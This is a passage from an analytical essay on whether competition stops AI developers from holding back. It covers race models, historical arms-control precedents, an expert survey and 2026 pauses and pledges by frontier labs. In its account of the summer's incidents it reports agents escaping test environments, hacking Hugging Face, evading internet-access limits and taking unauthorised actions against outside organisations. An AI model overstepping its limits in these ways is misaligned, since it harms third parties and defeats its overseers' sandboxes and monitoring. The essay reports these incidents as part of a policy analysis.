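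If the rival holds back, however, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Suppose the country values its own victory at 1, extinction at 0 and its rival's victory at v, and values a world in which neither rushes halfway between the two victories. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so restraint is better whenever v is above about 0.11. Two such countries could both hold back unless they thought living under the other was nearly as bad as extinction. Carlsmith concludes that assuming the other side will defect can make it do so. He also allows that if the two projects could fail independently, the second might add danger of its own, and going slowly could then be the only rational choice for both.

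### How much safety a team gives up

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

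A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

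If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

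If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at full safety, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake by setting its own safety Δ lower, which gives it a success probability of s − Δ. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, so any higher safety level would give the second team a reason to overtake. In a close race, this limit is near zero.

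The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the danger here, as one would expect, and, more surprisingly, so does information. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about either side's capabilities take no risks, but they cause a disaster 42 per cent of the time once they know each other's capabilities. Without that information, a team can't tell whether it is narrowly ahead or hopelessly behind, so it expects little benefit from a small cut in safety.

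Only part of this pattern holds in general. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but when µ and e are both low, public information is safer than private. With two teams and both parameters at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters greatly, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take big risks. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

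The important parameter for premise 3 is e, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team that didn't mind would have no reason to cut corners on safety, however many competitors it had. The model also leaves out most of the ways that real rivals might escape this pressure. Its teams choose only once and can't make agreements, safety always slows them down, and the team with the highest score always wins.

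The result about information, and with it the case for secrecy, depends on the last assumption, that a narrow lead wins everything. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, allows for races in which a small lead improves the odds without settling the outcome. States that learn about each other may find they are close and slash safety, or find they are far apart and compete less. In this model, public information is less dangerous than private information, except when small leads are highly decisive. A state that overestimates its rival may also take risks that accurate information would have prevented.

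### Dangerous laggards and safer weapons

The simplest models also omit the option of waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology that they understand better as time passes. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

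The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. If enmity is high and the state is close enough to have a chance, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the state is very weak, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. The closeness of a race therefore isn't enough to tell how dangerous it is.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the states can both hold back the most powerful version as long as it carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster per deployment. Below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy it at once. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but raise the total danger. Larger improvements do reduce the total danger, and a smaller improvement is enough when enmity is high,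 because bitter rivals would have taken the risk anyway.

These findings describe the best case, because the paper focuses on the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several. In its calculations, the gap between the best and worst equilibria is widest when the incentive to cut corners is moderate. Each state then forgoes the riskier versions only if it expects the other side to do the same, as in the two-firm game when D is between 10 and 20.

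Enmity never lowers the danger in this model, so a leader has a selfish reason to seem less threatening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

### Grace's objection to the arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who surveys AI experts about risk, thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that declining to build a machine that might destroy humanity deserves at least as much thought as building a better one first. Carlsmith takes his game theory mainly from her.

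She wrote in Time in 2023 that somebody could in theory get ahead and win an ordinary arms race. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even a selfish player would lose by rushing. She listed other factors that matter: how much safety a slower pace adds, whether one developer's precautions protect the others, how bad it is to come second, how much danger each extra racer adds, and how the others respond. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by treading carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he thinks someone else might sprint less carefully.

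In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that companies and governments can race to build AI without being in a situation that rewards racing. Chess champions can likewise play chess as hard as they like when all the prizes are for draughts. Her title refers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before enemy cities do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

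This objection seriously weakens the claim that a race is inevitable. People who believe that incentives force everyone to race will accept great harm to others and won't try to negotiate, and neither is justified if the incentives actually favor restraint. The objection does less to weaken the prediction that firms will race, because firms act on their beliefs. A developer that expects to gain from racing will race, even if it is mistaken. Carlsmith adds that a player who doubts the danger will rush whatever the others do, and wouldn't even want an agreement under which everybody slowed down. That makes the situation worse than a stag hunt, and in one respect worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would accept such an agreement.

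Grace also grants that payoffs for a player can differ from payoffs for society. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers at those companies may care a great deal. So racing could make sense for the companies even if it is foolish for everyone else. Evidence about the danger could stop companies that are racing by mistake, but companies that really do benefit from racing will continue until somebody changes their incentives.

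### The case for restraint and its dangers

Carlsmith calls the ability to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". A single developer can use its lead over competitors to do safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race, but that leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before. He therefore thinks collective restraint may be necessary, through regulation within a country or agreement between countries.

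He argues that developers will lose control of the next generation of AI if competition leaves them less time than they need to learn how to control it. But delay also does harm, because people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and other threats to civilisation remain. He estimates the deaths at about 0.75 per cent of the population a year (some 60 million among 8 billion people) and the risk from other threats at 0.1 per cent. On those figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, favoured less delay, concluding that even ideal conditions generally justify waiting a few years at most.

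Both calculations assume that a pause works and has no side effects. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this within one country, where a regulator can examine a company's secrets, approve or refuse its next step, and keep the information from its competitors, as aviation and drug regulators do. Hostile states have no such neutral party. If an international body had to read American algorithms to judge whether a new system was safe, the United States would expect them to leak to China. States could avoid this problem by banning all further development, but then nobody could approve a safe system.

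Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Enforcing a worldwide limit might take a single international project, or one country with overwhelming military strength, and whoever controlled it could abuse it. Schmachtenberger fears the same outcome. Carlsmith also worries that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian governments, and he thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this drawback. A clumsy pause could also provoke a political backlash, or allow unreleased advances to build up and then reach society all at once.

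Even so, he concludes that the attempt deserves serious effort, alongside technical safety research, and that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and propose that countries prepare the means to halt frontier development worldwide, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. They rate the danger of losing control as low under such a halt and high under either an American national project or light regulation. But these ratings are their own judgements, and they also rate the halt as difficult to implement, with a middling risk of locking in a bad political order.

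For premise 3, Carlsmith's account suggests that competition blocks restraint more in some settings than in others. A government can enforce limits on the companies under it if it wants to, while rival governments have to find some way to manage without an outside enforcer.

### Asilomar and the nuclear treaties

Rivals have held back from a promising technology in several cases, so competition does not always rule out restraint. These cases are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace.

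In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories competing for discoveries largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health based rules for the research it funded on this approach. It later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

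Asilomar is a counterexample to the strict version of premise 3, but the temptation to cheat was small. Laboratories lost only some months of priority by waiting, and risked their reputations and grants if they cheated. In the two-firm game, this means the lone racer's reward was barely larger than the reward for restraint. Genentech, which commercialized the technique, did not exist until 1976. Frontier developers, by contrast, have investors who expect returns, no common funder who could discipline them, and foreign competitors beyond any one government's reach.

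Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the stakes for the rivals were as high as they could be. Their early history shows little restraint. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts, the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations proved flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so the race with Germany cannot be the whole reason the test went ahead. The war with Japan continued, and by then the project had money, staff and momentum of its own.

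In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. From 1972 the two superpowers accepted ceilings on missiles, and later treaties helped cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Dozens of other states gave up nuclear weapons programmes. These limits came too late to stop the first race, and they have not proved permanent. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The precedent supports the modest claim that bitter rivals can agree to stop adding to a danger once each can see what the other has.

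They may also need something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promises civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo the bomb. The pact can enforce itself, since each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither very wide nor very narrow.

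AI fits the nuclear pattern in that inspectors would know where to look. The most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and sit in large buildings that use a great deal of power. Algorithms are much harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI that does research could speed it up again.

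Dozens of states signed a convention banning biological weapons in 1972, but it had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years afterwards. An AI agreement that counted only chips might be verifiable at first, like the missile treaties, but gradually become as hard to verify as the biological weapons convention.

A country also gives up more by holding back on AI than by limiting its nuclear weapons. Warheads produce no income, and a state that already has thousands loses little by building no more. A more capable AI model can be useful in almost every industry. But if Grace is right that AI itself might win the competition, each side has a reason to stop regardless of what the other does.

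### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

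The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carry on as they are. The study defines this risk as developers or states racing for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its estimates for competitive dynamics and governance failure range from 14 to 17 per cent, which implies about 14 per cent for governance failure.

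The experts then assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, and the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent. Dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12. The study warns that risks with high ratings had more room to fall. That can't fully explain the pattern, because competitive dynamics started lower than those two but fell by more than half, a larger share than either of them. Environmental harm was still rated at 12 per cent with the precautions, which suggests that these experts found it harder to remedy than competitive dynamics.

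The experts don't appear to regard the race as unstoppable, but their lower figure assumes that companies and governments act, and under premise 3, competition prevents this. They estimated how much precautions would help, and nobody asked them how likely the precautions were. Someone who fully accepts premise 3 could therefore agree with both figures.

The percentages are also averages of personal judgements. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, many may have joined because they were worried, and only 34 to 163 people rated each risk. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, although at least one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues count anything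 above a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy, so their definition could include an expensive software failure as well as a war.

The survey's greatest limitation for settling the dispute between acceleration and amplification is that it covers only risks from AI. It does not estimate how likely wars, environmental damage or failures of government would be over the same five years without AI. A 14 per cent chance of catastrophe from governance failure could be almost entirely new risk, or it could consist mostly of failures that would have happened anyway, with AI merely involved.

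## Whether AI companies and their owners hold back

Events in 2026 give some idea of how likely companies are to take the precautions that Saeri and colleagues asked about. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), paused or postponed some of their most valuable work. Premise 3 implies that competition should have prevented this. But both companies kept releasing new models, and in February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop when its safeguards fell short.

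### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test each new model for dangerous abilities and to hold back any it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other developers issued similar policies, all of them voluntary.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic argued that when a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic was applying premise 3 to itself. Its argument holds only if its presence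 at the frontier removes more danger than its own models add, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

The new condition also releases the company from its pledge in a close race, when the pledge matters most. A promise might change a developer's behaviour then, whereas a developer far ahead of everyone can stop without losing much, even if it has made no promise. The race is close now, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

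Critics had complained about retreats before. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model at its third safety level before fully defining the fourth, despite promising to define it first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A month before the February rewrite, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had in effect reaffirmed his commitment to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. Anthropic soon used the same reasoning to justify the rewrite.

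Anthropic's pledge was a poor predictor of its behavior. The company still paused some of its training within six months of dropping the pledge.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons.

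OpenAI cited both developments when it disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new standards. OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

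Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when the two-week pause had begun, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. Without a start date, outsiders could not compare the pause with the company's normal schedule or tell whether it had interrupted anything important.

A second, broader pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming, and its only condition was that it be confident in additional safeguards.

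On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Giving up a product launch was a greater sacrifice than delaying an experiment, but later models still followed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes scores that OpenAI published in November for models up to GPT-6.2 and a further model still inside the company.

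In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations during badly configured tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Other training continued. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had also halted external cyber evaluations. The company told reporters that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic set the security criteria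 that each reassigned team had to meet, and outsiders learned of the pauses from the company.

All these decisions followed an accident or a worrying test, which makes them weaker evidence against premise 3 than they appear. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so stopping may be the profitable choice. In the two-firm game, the accident raised the firm's own expected loss. The pauses show that companies will stop when carrying on becomes dangerous to them, but not that they would give up an advantage to protect people outside the company.

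### More than a thousand employees and one chief executive

In July, a total of 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the most capable AI's advance so that safeguards can catch up. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

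This is unusually direct testimony for premise 3, because the signatories work under the pressure they describe. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". However, the belief that nobody can stop alone also suits anyone who would rather not stop. Signing also took little commitment, since the statement asked for the option of slowing down and did not bind any company to use it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further and hoped that the developers would begin designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

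Amodei took a step in that direction on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He also promised to accept evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right", but the post contained no commitment.

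Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied the whole industry did not need to slow down, and had pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was defending restraint by individual companies, which the employees said competition makes difficult.

Evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, and they were the easiest of Amodei's three proposals to adopt. But they could make a later slowdown believable, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see which training runs a company had planned and which it had really stopped. Altman's quick agreement also supports what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and the others copy it. One way this works, according to Amodei, is that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the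 companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which discusses Amodei's later essay, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He doubts that the first race justifies the second, because he believes that even the best practices are inadequate. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place.

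### Six weeks and fourteen days

The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, before developers refine it for particular uses. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

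Anthropic's delay is better evidence against premise 3 than the summer's pauses because it was not a reaction to an accident. The company also moved dozens of technical employees from teams that build and run its models to safety and related work, and more than 100 further transfers were under way, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was disappointed with progress on security in January.

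The six-week delay has a modest effect on progress. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks is worth about 1.6 points. The real loss is probably smaller, since small-scale research continued and would make up part of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The effect on competition looks larger. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which is reasonable if the leading American companies are only about three months apart, because six weeks is nearly half of that gap. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

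Outsiders would find this delay harder to verify than a pause in a training run that has already begun. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, and a company waiting for chips or data would also start late. Evaluators who had seen the original schedule could verify the delay.

Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use that model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

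A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. Suppose each model helps build the next and a generation takes 120 days. Adding a 14-day wait would slow the process by at most 12 per cent. If automation cut a generation to 14 days, the same wait would double that time. However fast research became, a 14-day wait for each model would limit development to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. The limit would be looser if researchers kept making progress with the previous model while they waited.

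The gap between these two waiting periods is the best available measure of how competition affects restraint. Amodei thinks the law should require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14. Some of the gap may reflect caution about a new procedure, which the company describes as an experiment. But it is also what one would expect if competition leaves Anthropic room for some restraint, but less than the company believes is needed.

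### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

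Altman and Brockman pointed to the pause in September, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not announce a new one. They argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Their proposal does not restrain anyone yet because, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

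They did suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives each successive piece of the text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options.

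Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores the previous week. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so publishing them was a small but real sacrifice that other companies could see. The measure has serious gaps as a basis for limits. Mowshowitz notes that a model's score depends on how it divides text into pieces. For instance, a model with a perplexity of 4 on short pieces would score 16 if the pieces were twice as long, even though its predictions were no worse.

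The larger problem is that perplexity captures only pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. OpenAI says it would also use other evaluations, and the limit would have to rely heavily on them.

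### New models and new shareholders

The same companies kept releasing stronger models throughout this period. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its training pause, though it restricted the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pauses, and Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Both companies said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it.

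The restraint may still have been real despite these releases, because a model that comes out in September finished most of its training earlier, and a pause in August would mainly delay later models. It will take until well into 2027 to see whether the November delay lengthened the gap between generations. If Anthropic's next model arrives on the usual schedule, the company either made up the time or had not given up much.

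Not all of their competitors slowed down. When OpenAI announced its August pause, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta's acceleration. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. This is what premise 3 predicts when one company hesitates, though nobody has shown that Google or Meta sped up because others slowed.

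Investors could add to the pressure. In June, Anthropic floated the option of pausing frontier development, just after it had raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to go public (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing in history according to UA.News. People who buy shares at such a price expect rapid growth. After OpenAI's August pause, the technology journalist Heath (2026) wrote that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company had done the same.

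But in the first test, Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, because this one was short and the company had repeatedly warned them that it would have to balance safety against commerce. Amodei's essay also described how quickly Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was helping the company replace outside software with its own, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic was becoming more powerful and ignored the delay. A pause that lasted through a quarter or two of disappointing sales would put far more pressure on the company.

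### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think AI companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics repeated the charge after Dario Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents keep newcomers out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objected that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

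Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, came to believe after years of reporting on technology companies that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. But a sincere executive can still favour the version of a rule that suits his company.

The terms of the proposals are better evidence. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they followed federal rules. An incumbent seeking shelter through regulation would normally want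 a single national rulebook and protection from lawsuits, the usual benefits of regulation for large firms.

This is a better reply to Le Pogam than to Hot Air. A start-up that grew into a serious rival would cross the thresholds and face costs that Anthropic had already absorbed, but it would be far from shut out of the market. The conflict of interest among auditors is real, but a law could reduce it by requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and barring those that depend on the companies they inspect. A rule can also both help an incumbent and make the public safer, as drug approval does.

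Another objection is that Anthropic's reputation for caution does harm. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried. But Shapira thinks they make the AI race look respectable, because if people who fear AI are willing to build it, it seems acceptable for anyone else to build it too.

### Owners who cannot be outvoted

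Premise 3 also covers the wealthy people who own AI companies, some of whom answer to hardly anyone. Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta but has about 61 per cent of the votes, because the company has a class of shares with ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026.

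Such owners have less excuse than a hired executive who claims that shareholders would replace him if he slowed down. If Zuckerberg stopped training frontier models, other investors could sell their shares or sue, but they could not outvote him. He used some of this freedom when Meta delayed Muse. Concentrated control removes one of the pressures behind premise 3, so an owner who keeps racing does so because he wants to win, fears what a rival would do with the technology, or doubts that it is dangerous.

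Musk's record suggests that such motives can be strong enough without pressure from shareholders. In March 2023, the same month he set up xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. He may have believed that everyone should stop but that he should compete if they did not, which is consistent in a stag hunt. But his later agreement with Amodei is poor evidence of what he will do.

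Formal power to stop a company can also fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. An owner with a majority of votes is less vulnerable to investor pressure than that board was, but researchers can still leave for a competitor.

Owners and executives also spend money to influence the rules that might restrain them. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Fifteen months later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. He could consistently hold both positions if he objects mainly to differing state laws, but his donations could weaken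 the governments that would have to enforce the limits. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI rules in February 2026, the same month it dropped its own pledge to pause. These sums are small for the people involved, since $100 million is about an eighth of one per cent of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

Race rhetoric is even easier to use. If a rival country will build a dangerous system whatever anyone else does, holding back looks pointless, so executives who want to build have good reason to say this. Carlsmith warns that the claim can also be self-fulfilling. Even advocates of pacing use this language. The Decoder reported that Amodei's June essay presented AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of states. Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's support for restricting chip exports, had already warned in January that such an adversarial tone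 was unlikely to lead to a good outcome.

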